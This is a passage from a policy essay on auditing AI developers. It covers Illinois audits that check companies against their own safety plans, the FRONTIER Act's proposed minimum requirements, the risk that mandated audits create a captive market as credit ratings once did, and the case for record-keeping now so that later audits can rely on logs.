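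Audits can also reward companies for promising little. In Illinois, auditors check developers against their own plans. A developer that promises to investigate incidents "promptly" will probably pass. One that promises to do it within 24 hours and takes 30 will fail, even though it may well be safer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting the regulator set minimum requirements for the plans. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from making companies describe their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work. That is an improvement, but a company could still pass with weak procedures that work as described.

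A legal requirement also gives auditors guaranteed customers. American financial regulators once wrote credit ratings into many of their rules, so banks and funds needed the ratings whether or not they trusted them. After the 2008 crisis, Congress told regulators to remove the ratings from their rules. A law that requires audits of AI agents without anyone to inspect the auditors could create a similar market, where companies buy audits whether or not they trust them.

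The most serious objection is that standards written now may be wrong. The Washington Examiner article argues that the tests needed for catastrophic risks do not exist yet, so the government should license private verifiers to develop them instead of only paying its own staff to do so. A law that names today's tests could keep companies working towards them long after researchers have found better ones.

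This is a good reason not to write detailed tests for catastrophic risks into law. It is a much weaker reason to leave spending limits unchecked, because vendors can already test those. It also does not justify delaying record-keeping requirements. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made as events happened. An auditor in 2028 could apply a new method to events from 2027, but only if logs of those events had been kept.
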